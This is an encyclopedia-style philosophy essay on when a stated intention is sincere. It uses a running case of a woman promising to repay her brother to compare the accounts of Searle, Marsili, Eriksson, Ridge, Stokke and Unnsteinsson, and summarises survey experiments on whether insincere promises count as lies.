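# Sincerity of self-reports: when a dominant motive makes a stated intention insincere

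## What a report of one's own intention claims

A self-report is a statement in which a speaker ascribes a belief, an intention or a motive to herself, such as "I think the shop is shut", "I intend to pay you back" or "I'm doing this for your sake". People rely on such statements because they can't observe each other's minds directly. Philosophers of language, mind and action have long asked what makes a self-report sincere. The question is hardest when the speaker has another motive, such as a stronger desire or an undisclosed aim, that will prevail. Some answers make the sincerity of her report depend on which of her motives prevails. This report calls any test of that kind a "dominance criterion". No single theory has that name, and the tests differ over what has to dominate what.

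Ana owes her brother money and tells him, "I intend to repay you by June." Whether she is sincere depends on her state of mind and on what exactly she is telling him.

### Assertion, sincerity, lying and deception

An assertion is a speech act that presents something as true. Uttering a declarative sentence isn't enough to assert something. Eriksson (2009) points out in *Straight talk* that someone who says "It is raining" merely to test her voice has asserted nothing and owes nobody a reason for it.

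The most common view among philosophers is that a speech act is sincere if and only if the speaker has the state of mind that the act serves to express: a belief for an assertion, an intention for a promise, gratitude for thanks. Eriksson finds this view in John Searle's work on speech acts.

On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement to another person, believing it false and intending that person to believe it true. The statement doesn't have to be false. In Sartre's story "The Wall", a prisoner tells his interrogators that the comrade they want is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. The prisoner lied, on this definition, although what he said was true. A speaker who repeats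 a falsehood they honestly believe does not lie. Several philosophers have argued that a lie doesn't need an intention to deceive, as *Lying and Deception* notes, but Ana wants her brother to believe her in every version of her story, so her case doesn't depend on that dispute.

A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, and a speaker can try to deceive without lying. For example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. Her answer is true, but it suggests that she hasn't seen him, when she went out with him last night.

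### Four things "I will repay you" can do

If Ana uses the shorter sentence, "I will repay you," she might be doing any of four things, and quite possibly several at once.

She might be reporting an intention, telling her brother a fact about her state of mind much as she might tell him that she has a headache. The report is true if she has the intention and false if she doesn't.

She might be expressing the intention, which means voicing it without describing it. Eriksson compares this to shouting "Hurrah", which reports nothing and so can't be true or false, but can still be insincere. He concludes that a speech act's sincerity depends on what it expresses, and its truth on what it reports.

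If she is promising, she gives her brother a claim on her, and she breaks her word if she never pays, even if she spoke honestly. Breaking the promise would not show that it was faulty when she made it, as insincerity would.

Ana might instead be predicting, since the same words can express a prediction or an intention. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, distinguished the two by how a speaker would justify what she said. (Anscombe calls the ordinary forecast an "estimate" and uses "prediction" more broadly.) Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, illustrates this with Anscombe's example of a student who announces "I am going to fail this exam." If he justifies this by saying that he has failed every other exam in the class, he is giving evidence for a prediction. If he says that he really wants to annoy his parents, he is giving a reason for failing, and so has expressed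 an intention. Ana could similarly defend her sentence as a prediction by pointing out that her bonus arrives in May and the bank will take the debt out of it automatically, or as an expression of intention by saying that her brother needs the money for his roof. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general test that a first-person statement about the future expresses an intention, rather than a mere prediction, if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that asks for the agent's reasons for acting.

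Anscombe also notes that an expression of intention in the future tense can turn out false because the speaker is lying or because she fails to carry the intention out. On the face of it, only the lie bears on her sincerity.

Ana's words, "I intend to repay you by June", do more than report an intention, because she knows that her brother will plan on having the money. Paul Grice observed that it is odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) sets out one explanation, that intending to do something may include believing that one will do it. But people seem able to intend without the belief. A forgetful man intends to post his bills on the way to work but doesn't believe that he will, because he knows he is forgetful. Defenders of the belief view reply that he intends only to try. If they are wrong, Ana can truthfully say that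 she intends to repay while doubting that she'll manage it, though her brother would surely want to know about the doubt.

The double use of the sentence causes a deeper problem, because the common view of sincerity picks out a different state of mind for each use. When the speaker uses the sentence to report her intention, she makes an assertion, and the state behind it is her belief that she has this intention, which philosophers call a higher-order belief. When she uses it to express her intention, the state behind it is the intention itself. A speaker usually has both states or neither, so the difference is easy to miss.

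### Wanting, intending and resolving

Intending to do something involves wanting to do it, at least in the weak sense in which a person who grudgingly does her duty wants to do it. But a person can want to do something without intending to do it. Michael Bratman, whose planning theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, holds that even a predominant desire isn't enough for an intention, because it need not commit the person to acting. Ana may want to repay her brother more than she wants to do anything else with the money and still not have decided to repay him.

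Someone who intends to do something is settled on doing it. On Bratman's account, an intention controls conduct, and the person who has it is disposed to keep it without reopening the question and reasons from it to the means. Suppose Ana intends to repay by June and believes she can do so only by putting aside 200 a month. If she keeps the goal and the belief but forms no intention to save, she is incoherent. She can resolve this by starting to save or by giving up the goal. While she keeps both the goal and the belief, she can't coherently plan to spend the same 200 on a car.

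A resolution is an intention that a person forms to hold out against desires she expects to have later. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton describes someone who now wants to work tonight more than she wants to do anything else, but who knows that by the evening she will prefer various temptations. She decides now so that her decision will stand when her preferences change.

This changes the meaning of weakness of will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* records that philosophers have traditionally used the phrase for acting against one's own better judgement, or akrasia. Holton thinks this misses the ordinary idea. A man who is convinced by every argument for giving up meat, but cheerfully admits that he has never intended to stop eating it, acts against his judgement. Few would call him weak-willed, though they would say it of a man who keeps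 vowing to stop and keeps giving in. So Holton defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution in the face of the desires it was supposed to defeat. Because the revision must be unreasonable, someone who resolves to go two days without water, just to see what it feels like, isn't weak if he drinks when the thirst becomes enormous. Someone who drops a plan to eat at one restaurant because another now appeals to her more isn't weak either, but at worst fickle.

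On Holton's definition, a person can show weakness of will only in abandoning a resolution she has made. Anyone who accuses Ana of weakness of will in this sense therefore grants that she once meant to pay.

Self-deception is a different failing, in which a person holds or professes a false view because she wants it to be true, despite having evidence against it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* retells Alfred Mele's example of Sid, who is in love with his classmate Roz. When she refuses him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend, he thinks she is playing hard to get. Theorists dispute whether self-deceivers deceive themselves on purpose and whether they also hold the true belief. The false view can be about the world, as Sid's is, or about the person's own mind.

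### Four versions of Ana

In the first version, Ana knows she does not intend to repay. She says the sentence to keep her brother quiet. We will call her the lying Ana.

In the second case, when the gambling Ana speaks, she firmly intends to repay. She saves through the spring, then gambles the savings away in May.

In the third case, called the money-keeping Ana, Ana believes that she intends to repay the money and says so with a clear conscience, but all her planning is aimed at keeping it.

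In the fourth case, the loan-seeking Ana says the sentence to get a second loan and believes she is lying. She is wrong, because she is in fact settled on repaying. She has been turning down expenses and saving up the money, and she will hand it over by June if nothing gets in the way.

| Version | Does she intend to repay when she speaks? | Does she believe that she intends to? |
|---|---|---|
| Lying Ana | No | No |
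| Gambling Ana | Yes | Yes |
| Money-keeping Ana | No, to judge by her planning | Yes |
| Loan-seeking Ana | Yes | No |

The lying Ana is insincere on every account. The best argument for calling the gambling Ana sincere is that she has exactly the same two entries as a sister who pays on time. Anyone who rejects this argument has to say that the urge to gamble was already dominant on the day she spoke, so her intention was never quite settled.

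The loan-seeking Ana resembles Sartre's prisoner. As Pepp's *Truth Serum, Liar Serum, and Some Problems about Saying what You Think is False* sets it out, the untruthfulness condition on lying requires only that a speaker says something she believes is false. Ana meets that condition and wants her brother to believe her, so she lies by the traditional definition, even though she has the intention that her words express.

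The case of the Ana who keeps the money is harder still. She has no thought that contradicts her words. Whenever her brother asked, even after three glasses of wine, she would say June and feel no unease. On the traditional definition she can't be lying, because she believes what she says. But when her pay goes up, she puts the extra into a deposit that she can't withdraw until winter, and when her brother suggests a standing order, she finds a reason to wait. If Bratman is right about what an intention is, nothing in Ana functions as an intention to repay, and something functions very effectively as an intention to keep the money. Her report looks false. Is it also insincere, or is she just mistaken about herself, as she might be about her own height?

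One reason to call this a mere mistake is that she presents herself exactly as she takes herself to be, and it is hard to see what more honesty could require. But the mistake is suspiciously convenient, because it keeps her brother patient and lets her think well of herself while the money stays where it is. Ordinary mistakes about oneself, such as misjudging one's height, don't usually benefit the person who makes them. When June passes, her brother will probably say "You never meant it", and her bank statements will support him.

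Philosophers disagree about how much the bank statements can settle. Anscombe thought that an enquiry into a person's intention should begin with what she actually does, although people are tempted to search her mind first and consider her conduct last. She also asks whether a man who knowingly pumps poisoned water into a house can fix his intentions just by declaring that he was doing his job. According to Speaks, one reading of her argument confuses how people find out about intentions with what intentions are. Physicists learn about electrons from blips on a measuring device, but electrons don't consist of blips. If he is right, Ana's conduct is strong evidence that she lacks the intention, but someone could still maintain that she has it and that it doesn't affect what she does.

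### Where a motive can dominate

A motive here is a desire, aim or drive that moves someone to act, whether or not she is aware of it. (Anscombe would object, because she denies that motives are causes.) The dominant motive is the one that prevails over the others, and in Ana's case it can do so in three places.

A motive can prevail in what she does, as when she gambles in May instead of repaying, whatever she meant in February. The motive that prevails needn't be her strongest desire. Holton argues that people keep their resolutions by exercising willpower, a separate faculty, and that they can do so even against strong contrary desires.

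A motive can also control what Ana says. Speakers ordinarily make assertions to tell the truth, but an ulterior motive can override that aim. The lying Ana speaks to keep her brother quiet, and the loan-seeking Ana speaks to get more money out of him. The loan-seeking Ana's ulterior motive determines what she says but doesn't change what she plans to do.

The last is what she believes about herself. The money-keeping Ana says what she believes, so anyone who looks only for an ulterior motive behind her words will find her sincere. If she is deceiving herself, her wish to keep the money shaped that belief before she spoke. Judging her by her conduct would show that she is insincere. But anyone who judges by conduct has to consider when it happened, or he will also judge the gambling Ana insincere, though she saved all spring.

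## Sincerity as having the attitude one expresses

The money-keeping Ana has a clear conscience. On the common view of sincerity that isn't enough, because what counts is whether she has the state of mind that her words express. Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, pairs kinds of speech act with such states and calls the expressed state the act's sincerity condition. For three familiar kinds, the conditions are:

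- An assertion is sincere if and only if the speaker believes what she asserts.
- A request is sincere if and only if the speaker wants the hearer to do what she asks.
- A promise is sincere if and only if the speaker intends to do what she promises.

An insincere speaker still expresses the state she lacks. A host who begs her guests to stay another hour, while hoping they will refuse, has expressed a wish that she doesn't have. Searle's evidence is that "I promise to do it, but I don't intend to" sounds wrong, though it isn't a contradiction, while "He promised to do it, but he didn't intend to" sounds fine. A person who promises presents herself as having the intention, so she can't disown it as she promises. Marsili (2016), in *Lying by promising*, suggests that expressing a state is just representing oneself as being in it.

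In Searle's analysis, an insincere promise is still a promise. Anyone who promises takes responsibility for intending to act, whether or not they do intend to. Searle makes the general point in *The structure of illocutionary acts* (1969) that a speaker can perform an act defectively and still have performed it. So if the lying Ana promised to repay, confessing that she never meant to would not release her from the promise.

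Ana can make a promise by saying "I promise", but she can't form an intention by saying "I intend".

### Why a hearer would want this kind of sincerity

On Searle's view, a sincere speaker believes what he asserts. Anyone who knows that he is sincere therefore knows what he believes, so Eriksson calls the view "Sincerity as Showing." In Eriksson's example of insincerity, a witness who saw Jane steal a car tells the owner that John did it. The witness expresses a belief he doesn't have, and if the owner trusts him, she will be wrong about what he believes as well as about who stole the car.

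The best argument for the view concerns why Ana's brother wonders whether she is sincere. He wants to know whether she is going to put the money aside, not what her character is like. If she could be sincere without intending to pay, learning that she was sincere wouldn't tell him that.

The guarantee comes from the definition, though, and it helps the brother only if he can tell that she is sincere. He can judge from her manner and her record whether she is trying to mislead him. But if sincerity also requires having the intention, he has to establish that she has it before he can call her sincere, and whether she has it is what he wanted to find out. A defender can reply that what sincerity is and how to detect it are separate questions, and that people who try to be honest about their intentions usually have the intentions they state.

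### Two ways to promise insincerely

Searle's only condition for a promise to be sincere is that the speaker intends to do what she promises. A sincere promiser also believes it is possible for her to do it, but Searle takes this belief to follow from the intention.

Marsili argues that a sincere promise requires more than an intention to keep it. You cannot promise to feed a walrus, he argues, without also asserting that you will feed it, and that assertion has its own sincerity condition. So a promise is insincere if the speaker does not intend to keep it, believes that they will not keep it, or both. He points out that a promise to give someone a lift sounds just as odd followed by "but I don't believe I will" as by "but I don't intend to".

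Intending to do something and believing that one will do it usually go together, but not always. A mechanic might promise to repair a car by next week, meaning to do his best but almost certain that the damage is too serious. On Searle's condition he is sincere. Marsili holds that he is sincere in promising but insincere in the assertion that comes with the promise, which is enough to make him a liar, though not a typical one.

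On Marsili's view, the belief condition doesn't require certainty. He thinks an assertion is insincere only if the speaker is more confident that it is false than that it is true. If Ana thinks she has a 70 per cent chance of repaying by June, she can therefore sincerely promise to do so, provided she intends to.

His intention condition is less definite, because he sometimes words it as not intending to act and sometimes as intending not to act. If Ana hasn't decided whether to repay, she lacks the intention to repay, but she doesn't intend to keep the money either. Searle's view requires the first wording, since the undecided Ana lacks the state that a promise expresses.

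### What people call a lie

The philosopher J. L. Austin held that a promise the speaker doesn't intend to keep is "perhaps misleading, probably deceitful and doubtless wrong" but not a lie. Marsili and Miklos Kurthy asked ordinary speakers whether such a promise is a lie. In their first experiment, 166 US residents recruited online each read one of four short stories about Coco and Baba.

In the drinking story, Baba doesn't like her husband Coco to drink and asks whether he will be drinking at a party. He tells her not to worry and promises that he won't. In both versions of the story, he intends to drink. In the first, he is almost certain he will find something to drink. In the second, he will try to drink but is almost certain he won't succeed, because he believes the hosts never serve alcohol.

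In the repair story, Baba needs her car next week to visit her family. Coco, the mechanic, tells her not to worry and promises to repair it in time. In one version, he does not intend to repair it and is almost certain that he won't. In the other, he intends to repair it and will try, but is almost certain that he will fail.

Participants then answered whether Coco had told a lie.

| Coco's promise | Does he intend to keep it? | Does he expect to keep it? | Participants who called it a lie |
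|---|---|---|---|
| Not to drink | No | No | 38 of 40 |
| Not to drink | No | Yes | 40 of 44 |
| To repair the car | No | No | 39 of 41 |
| To repair the car | Yes | No | 30 of 41 |

Some participants might have said "lie" only because they had to answer yes or no, so a second experiment gave 104 new participants a seven-point scale. Of the 25 who read about the drinker who expected to stay sober, 21 placed his promise on the "lie" side of the midpoint, and 22 of 25 did the same for the mechanic who meant to try. A third experiment let 55 people call Coco deceptive without calling him a liar. Even so, 24 of 26 said the drinker lied, and 26 of 29 said the mechanic did.

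The drinker's results are the most telling. Nearly everyone called him a liar even though he will probably keep his promise and knows it, so they can't have been judging him by what was likely to happen. This fits the intention condition very well. The mechanic's results support the belief condition, but less clearly, because he tells a customer not to worry about a car that he thinks is beyond saving. Participants may have held that false reassurance against him as well as the promise.

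The lower figure for the mechanic in the first experiment doesn't show that intentions matter more than beliefs. Marsili used a different story for each attitude, since it is hard to describe someone who expects to repair a car but doesn't intend to. People might react differently to Baba's marriage and Baba's car regardless of what Coco intends or believes. Marsili suspects that the stories differ morally, because the drinker acts in bad faith while the mechanic has only promised too much. The gap between the two figures had disappeared by the third experiment.

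The study has two further limits as a way to choose between accounts of sincerity. Participants judged whether Coco lied, not whether he was sincere. And in every version Coco knows whether he has the intention, so we can't tell from the answers whether participants cared that the intention was missing or that Coco knew it was missing.

### A promise more likely to be kept without the intention

Pruss (2020), in *Sincerity and promises*, questions whether a sincere promiser must intend to keep the promise. In his example, a man borrows a microscope and promises to return it when the owner asks. He knows the request will remind him of the promise and that he will then keep it, so he doesn't clutter his mind by forming an intention. Pruss thinks he is sincere. In a comment, Martin Cooke objected that the borrower can be so confident only because he already intends to keep his word. Pruss answered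 that someone who intends to leave in half an hour keeps an eye on the clock, whereas the borrower isn't watching for the moment to return the microscope. Cooke seems to have the stronger argument. If an intention is a commitment that a person keeps without reopening the question, as Bratman holds, the borrower has one, and he can have it without thinking about the microscope.

Another of Pruss's cases is harder to dismiss. A drinker promises a friend, who is helping him stay sober, that he will stop. They both know that he has broken this promise many times. This time a neuroscientist is observing his brain. If she detects, while he is promising, that he intends to keep his word, she will erase his memory of the promise. If he doesn't intend to keep it, he will remember the promise when he is tempted to drink, and it may hold him back. He knows all this, so he knows that he is more likely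 to stay sober if he promises without intending to keep his word.

He is insincere on both Searle's view and Marsili's. Yet his friend wants him sober, and the way he has promised gives them the best chance of that. Hearers usually care whether a promiser intends to keep the promise because people tend to do what they intend. Here the intention would make him less likely to keep the promise, so anyone who still wants to require the intention needs a different reason.

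Pruss thinks a promise normally puts the speaker under an obligation and tells the hearer that the speaker will act as promised. The drinker's friend knows his record too well to take his promise to stop as information about what he will do, but still takes it to mean that he at least intends to stop. If the drinker lets his friend believe this without intending to stop, he deceives him. Pruss concludes that such a drinker should tell his friend that he doesn't even intend to keep the promise.

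If the drinker takes this advice, he will say something very close to "I promise to stop, but I don't intend to". Searle thought nobody could say this without absurdity, but it makes sense once the drinker has explained about the neuroscientist. The promise is also very candid, yet on Searle's view it is still insincere.

A defender could answer that the drinker must intend to stop, or he would have no reason to promise. Pruss would have to reply that the drinker aims only at a better chance of stopping, and the case depends on that fine distinction. Even if the distinction holds, intending to pay makes Ana more likely to pay, so her brother has both reasons to care whether she intends to.

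### Michael and Sara

Cases of people who are wrong about their own minds are more common than cases involving neuroscientists, and they are a more serious problem for Searle's view. Eriksson describes two such people.

Michael mistakenly believes that he likes cherries. When someone asks, he says "Cherries, yummy". He has expressed a liking that he lacks, so on Searle's view he isn't sincere. But he isn't trying to mislead anybody, because he wants his listener to believe what he believes about himself. If he is sincere, a speaker can be sincere without having the state she expresses.

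Sara believes that she dislikes vanilla ice cream, but she actually likes it. She wants to get into ice cream factories to stop production, and the guards keep out anyone they think dislikes vanilla. So she tells them "Vanilla ice-cream, yummy". On Searle's view she is sincere because she has the liking she expresses, even though she thinks she is tricking the guards. If she is insincere, then having the attitude one expresses isn't enough to be sincere.

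It matters that they exclaim rather than assert. If Michael had said "I like cherries", he would have expressed his belief that he likes them. He has that belief, so on Searle's view he would have been sincere. The two cases therefore count against Searle's view of promises and directly voiced attitudes, but not against his view of self-reports.

A defender of this view can accept that Michael is insincere and say that his insincerity is inadvertent. Anyone who treats Michael as an obvious counterexample assumes that people can't be insincere without knowing it, which is open to doubt. People sometimes decide, looking back, that an apology they made wasn't sincere, though they noticed nothing wrong at the time. Others will insist that insincerity requires aiming to misrepresent oneself, so nobody can be insincere by accident.

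Michael, who is wrong about cherries, and the Ana who keeps the money both lack the state they express and believe they have it, so Searle's condition gives the same verdict on each. Yet "inadvertently insincere" is a much stranger description of Michael than of Ana. The obvious difference is that Michael gets nothing out of his mistake, while Ana's keeps her brother patient. If that is why it seems fairer to call her insincere, then the motive behind a mistake affects how people judge sincerity, and Searle's condition leaves motives out.

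Sara's defender says that she is disingenuous but still sincere, because her words match what is in her mind, and people can mislead others while speaking sincerely. Eriksson retells a story about St Athanasius that seems to support this defence. His persecutors, rowing towards him on a river, asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he replied, and rowed on. He misled them with words that he believed. But Athanasius also took himself to believe what he said, whereas Sara doesn't take herself to like vanilla. His story shows at most that wanting to mislead doesn't make a speaker insincere, not that a speaker can be sincere when she thinks she is expressing a liking she doesn't have.

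Marsili thinks a small change can save the common view from such cases. He suggests adding that the speaker must be insincere "advertently", meaning that she is aware that the attitude she expresses differs from the one she has. Michael then counts as sincere because he is unaware of any difference, and Sara does because there is no difference to be aware of. Marsili offers a second wording as equally good, on which a speaker is insincere if she takes herself to have the opposite attitude more than the one she expresses. On this wording Michael is still sincere but Sara is insincere, so the two changes aren't equivalent. The second fits most people's reaction to Sara, but it depends on what she believes about herself, which is the starting point of a rival family of accounts. Either change also removes the common view's main advantage, since a hearer who knows that Michael is sincere no longer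 knows whether he likes cherries.

Eriksson doubts that there is one right answer, because he thinks "sincerity" covers several notions with different uses. Searle's notion serves the theoretical purpose of distinguishing speakers who have the state they express from those who don't, while people praise and blame speakers using a notion that depends more on what the speaker is trying to do. Eriksson may well be right about the word, but that doesn't settle Ana's case, because when her brother says "You never meant it", he is both denying that she had the intention and blaming her.

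### The four versions of Ana

"I intend to repay you by June" can report an intention, express it or amount to a promise, so each version of Ana's case needs more than one judgment about whether she is sincere.

| Version | Reporting her intention (Searle) | Expressing it or promising (Searle) | Promising (Marsili, without the repair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying Ana | Insincere | Insincere | Insincere |
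| Gambling Ana | Sincere | Sincere | Sincere, unless she expects not to pay |
| Money-keeping Ana | Sincere | Insincere, if she has no intention to repay | Insincere, if she has no intention to repay |
| Loan-seeking Ana | Insincere | Sincere | Insincere, if she expects not to pay |

On this account, the Ana who gambles was sincere because she had the intention in February, and nothing she does in May can change that. Marsili would ask whether she expected to gamble, since promising despite an expected temptation raises a separate difficulty.

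The loan-seeking Ana is in the same position as Sara, and her ulterior motive, getting the second loan, doesn't affect any of the verdicts. She is insincere in reporting an intention that she believes she lacks, and she would be just as insincere if she gained nothing by it. Marsili's condition can also count her promise as insincere, but only because of what she expects to do. If she thought that her brother would get the money out of her by June, she would believe that she was going to repay. Since she does intend to repay, her promise would then be sincere on Marsili's account, even though she would still think she was lying about her intention.

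When all Ana's planning serves to keep the money, her statement to her brother is a sincere report, because she believes she intends to repay, but an insincere promise, because she lacks that intention. Her brother could accept this answer, since he is relying on the promise. But the answer holds only if she has no intention to repay, and Searle's condition can't establish that. To serve as a dominance criterion, the condition needs a theory of intention on which nobody intends to repay while all their planning serves to keep the money. If an intention can exist without affecting what a person does, as Speaks's objection to Anscombe allows, Ana may have intended to repay all along, and on Searle's view her promise would then have been sincere.

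## Whether conscious or unconscious attitudes decide sincerity

On Searle's view, a speaker's sincerity depends on the attitudes she has, whether or not she knows she has them. So Michael, who is wrong about liking cherries, fails Searle's sincerity condition although he hides nothing. Several philosophers have concluded that sincerity depends instead on the speaker's view of her own mind, or on her conscious attitudes. Elmar Unnsteinsson disagrees, arguing that an attitude the speaker would deny having can determine both what she means and whether she is sincere.

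### What the speaker believes about her own mind

In 1978 the philosopher D. H. Mellor proposed that a sincere speaker asserts "what one believes one believes, not just what one believes" (quoted in Eriksson). Suppose Ana tells her brother that his wife is completely reliable. Ana thinks she trusts the wife, yet she quietly checks everything the wife tells her. If the checking shows that Ana doesn't believe what she said, she is insincere on Searle's view but sincere on Mellor's, because she believes that she believes it.

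Eriksson extends the idea from assertions to other speech acts. On this view, a promise is sincere if the speaker believes she intends to keep it, and an exclamation is sincere if she believes she has the feeling it expresses. Michael is therefore sincere, while Sara is insincere because she believes she dislikes the ice cream she praises.

A speaker can also be wrong about what her words express. In Eriksson's example, Elvis offends Priscilla and feels ashamed, but he doesn't regret what he did. He says "Sorry" because he thinks it expresses shame. But the word conventionally expresses regret, which Elvis doesn't believe he feels. If sincerity required speakers to believe they have the state their words actually express, Elvis would be insincere, even though he is doing his best to show Priscilla how he feels.

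Michael Ridge therefore makes sincerity depend on both beliefs. As Eriksson reports his account, a speech act is sincere if and only if the speaker believes she is in the state of mind that she believes it expresses. Elvis believes that he is ashamed and that "Sorry" expresses shame, so he is sincere. If he had felt only regret but had still said "Sorry" thinking that it expressed shame, he would have been insincere, even though the word would have fitted his feelings.

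Ridge's account has a drawback when speakers use words loosely. If Ana thinks "I intend to repay you" expresses only a hope, and she does hope to repay, the account counts her as sincere. Her brother takes the words in their usual sense and starts planning his roof. Ridge can answer that she has made a mistake about English and hasn't tried to mislead anyone. That seems fair, but her brother then has less reason to care whether she is sincere.

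The account also requires speakers to have some grasp of what beliefs and feelings are, because without it they couldn't have beliefs about their own. Eriksson notes that very young children may therefore be unable to speak sincerely. He is inclined to accept this, because he finds it hard to see them as truthful or deceitful in the relevant sense.

### Conscious attitudes

In *Lying and Insincerity* (2018), Andreas Stokke argues that insincerity is shallow, in the sense that it depends on a speaker's conscious attitudes and not on her deeper motivations. On his view, an utterance is insincere if what it communicates doesn't match those conscious attitudes.

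Mellor treats believing that one believes something as the same as consciously thinking it. The two usually occur together, but a person can do one without the other. Suppose a therapist persuades Ana that, deep down, she believes her brother despises her, yet whenever she thinks about him she concludes that he is fond of her. If she tells a friend "My brother despises me", she is saying what she believes she believes, so she is sincere by Mellor's wording. On Stokke's view she is insincere, because she consciously thinks he is fond of her. Stokke's verdict seems better, because the friend wants to know about the brother and Ana has told her the opposite of what she would conclude herself.

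According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Lying and Insincerity*, Stokke ties insincerity to the motives and beliefs that a speaker can be held responsible for. He treats mistakes about the world similarly, and agrees that a statement can be a lie even if it turns out to be true, as the statement by Sartre's prisoner does. Stokke would also call the loan-seeking Ana insincere, since she consciously believes she has no intention of paying.

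The appeal to responsibility is less convincing in the case where Ana keeps the money. People are often responsible for things they failed to notice. A driver who never checks his mirror is to blame for hitting a cyclist he didn't see. If Ana could have noticed what her planning was for, and had a motive for not noticing, she may be to blame for misleading her brother even though she had no conscious thought that contradicted her words. Stokke can reply that her fault is self-deception, which is separate from insincerity. But he then needs another reason to hold that insincerity depends only on conscious attitudes.

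Chan and Kahane, in *The Trouble with Being Sincere* (2011), accept that there are persuasive counterexamples to the simple condition that an assertion is insincere if and only if the speaker doesn't believe it. But they doubt the strategy of replacing this condition with a slightly different one. Other philosophers have suggested that an insincere speaker fails to express her belief, or doesn't believe that she believes what she asserts, or doesn't assent to it, or expresses none of these states. Chan and Kahane claim that all of these suggestions face counterexamples too.

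Their claim bears directly on Mellor, who defines sincerity by both assent and believing that one believes. It bears less directly on Ridge, whose condition adds a belief about what the words express, and on Stokke, whose account came later but uses conscious attitudes similar to assent. Even if all these definitions have exceptions, that wouldn't show that unconscious attitudes decide sincerity, which might still depend on something conscious that nobody has yet defined.

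### Whether a sincere speaker must have good grounds

Eriksson thinks that Ridge leaves out something that speakers usually do when they present themselves, which is to try to inform the listener. He develops a stricter notion, which he calls sincerity as a communicative virtue. It has four conditions:

- The speaker believes she is in the state of mind that she believes her words express.
- She wants the listener to believe, on the basis of what she says, that she is in that state.
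- She doesn't want the listener to conclude that she is in some state she thinks she lacks.
- She is properly justified in expressing the state that she thinks her words express.

The wish to inform matters because speakers sometimes lack it. Richard Moran describes a student who, in an exam on the causes of the American Civil War, repeats the account from the lectures, which played down slavery, though he isn't convinced by it. Moran thinks the student speaks insincerely, even though he isn't trying to misinform anybody. Eriksson answers that it would be very strange for the teacher to accuse him of insincerity, and just as strange to praise a classmate who was convinced for being sincere. Both students are showing that they understood the lectures, so Eriksson seems right that the question of their sincerity doesn't arise in an exam.

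A harder case is an innocent suspect who tells crooked police officers "I'm innocent", knowing that nothing will persuade them. Eriksson says the suspect is sincere in one sense but not communicatively sincere, because he can't intend to bring about something he thinks impossible. But Eriksson's condition, as worded, concerns only what the speaker wants, and the suspect presumably wants the officers to believe him.

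The ban on leading people to false conclusions covers the case of St Athanasius, who told his pursuers that Athanasius was "Not far away". He believed what he said, but knew they would infer that he wasn't Athanasius.

Eriksson's argument for the requirement of justification starts from David, a sex addict who has repeatedly promised his wife to stop sleeping with other women and has broken the promise almost at once each time. He now promises again, and believes that he intends to keep his word. Eriksson doubts that this promise is sincere in the sense that deserves praise, because David ought to know that he will fail. If David has just come back from rehab and has reason to trust his willpower, Eriksson finds it much more plausible to call him sincere. People rely on what speakers tell them, so they expect speakers to have taken some trouble to be right, and Eriksson regards speaking without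 that justification as a kind of deception.

David's case doesn't quite support Eriksson's condition, though. David may well be right that he intends to stop. He lacks good grounds for thinking he will succeed, but that belief is a prediction about his conduct, not a description of his present state of mind. He also meets Marsili's belief condition, because he expects, however unwisely, to keep his promise.

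A careless self-report involves a different mistake. Suppose a colleague asks Leo whether he minds sharing an office with her. He says "Not at all" without thinking, though he would have realized that he does mind if he had thought for a moment. If being justified in expressing a state means having good grounds for thinking one is in it, Leo fails Eriksson's condition. But "insincere" seems too harsh. If Leo had carelessly given his colleague the wrong directions to the station, she would call him thoughtless, and it isn't obvious why carelessness about his own mind should be worse. People also don't normally collect evidence before they say what they intend, but simply make up their minds and say so.

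Eriksson says that sincerity requires justification "at least sometimes", and that how much it requires may depend on the circumstances and on the relationship between speaker and listener. A husband making the same promise for the tenth time plausibly owes his wife more reflection than Leo owes his colleague.

The requirement works better for the Ana who wants to keep the money. She knows about the locked deposit and the standing order she avoided, and both count against her description of herself. Eriksson can therefore deny that she is communicatively sincere without claiming that she consciously misleads her brother. But he would have to say the same about a sister who did these things out of confusion and had no wish to keep the money. His condition depends on how good the speaker's grounds are, so her motive for overlooking the evidence makes no difference.

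### The golden bathtub

All of these accounts treat what the speaker believes about herself or consciously thinks as central. In *How to Express Implicit Attitudes* (2024), Unnsteinsson argues that this is a mistake about meaning and therefore about sincerity.

Unnsteinsson calls an attitude implicit if it is ready to influence what a person thinks and does, although she isn't disposed to ascribe it to herself. For example, a man who has deceived himself about going bald may believe deep down that he is bald, yet sincerely deny it even in private. An attitude is explicit if the person is disposed to say that she has it. Many attitudes are both implicit in their influence and openly acknowledged, but Unnsteinsson also allows for merely explicit attitudes, which consist only in a person's readiness to ascribe them to herself.

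Unnsteinsson cites evidence that unacknowledged states can shape speech. *Voice of authority* (Sorokowski and colleagues, 2019) found that professionals speak at a lower pitch when giving expert advice than when asked for directions. They seem unaware of doing it. Unnsteinsson suggests that they are guided by an attitude they wouldn't ascribe to themselves, perhaps something like a belief that this is their normal voice. He admits that other interpretations are possible. For instance, a simple habit could lower someone's pitch without any belief.

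His main argument doesn't ask readers for their gut reactions. It begins with two theories of what makes an utterance mean one thing and not another:

- **Intentionalism:** an utterance means what it does partly because the speaker intends to produce a certain attitude in the listener. Someone who asserts that it is raining intends the listener to believe that it is.
- **Expressionism:** an utterance means what it does partly because it stands in the right relation to an attitude of the speaker's own. Her belief that it is raining might have to cause her assertion, for example. On many versions, a liar only pretends to assert something.

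The theories are incompatible with each other. Unnsteinsson asks what each implies when a speaker has an implicit attitude that conflicts with an explicit one, and her sentence could express either. If one kind of attitude regularly determines what she means in such conflicts, he says that meaning has an "activation preference" for that kind. Common sense suggests that the preference would be for explicit attitudes.

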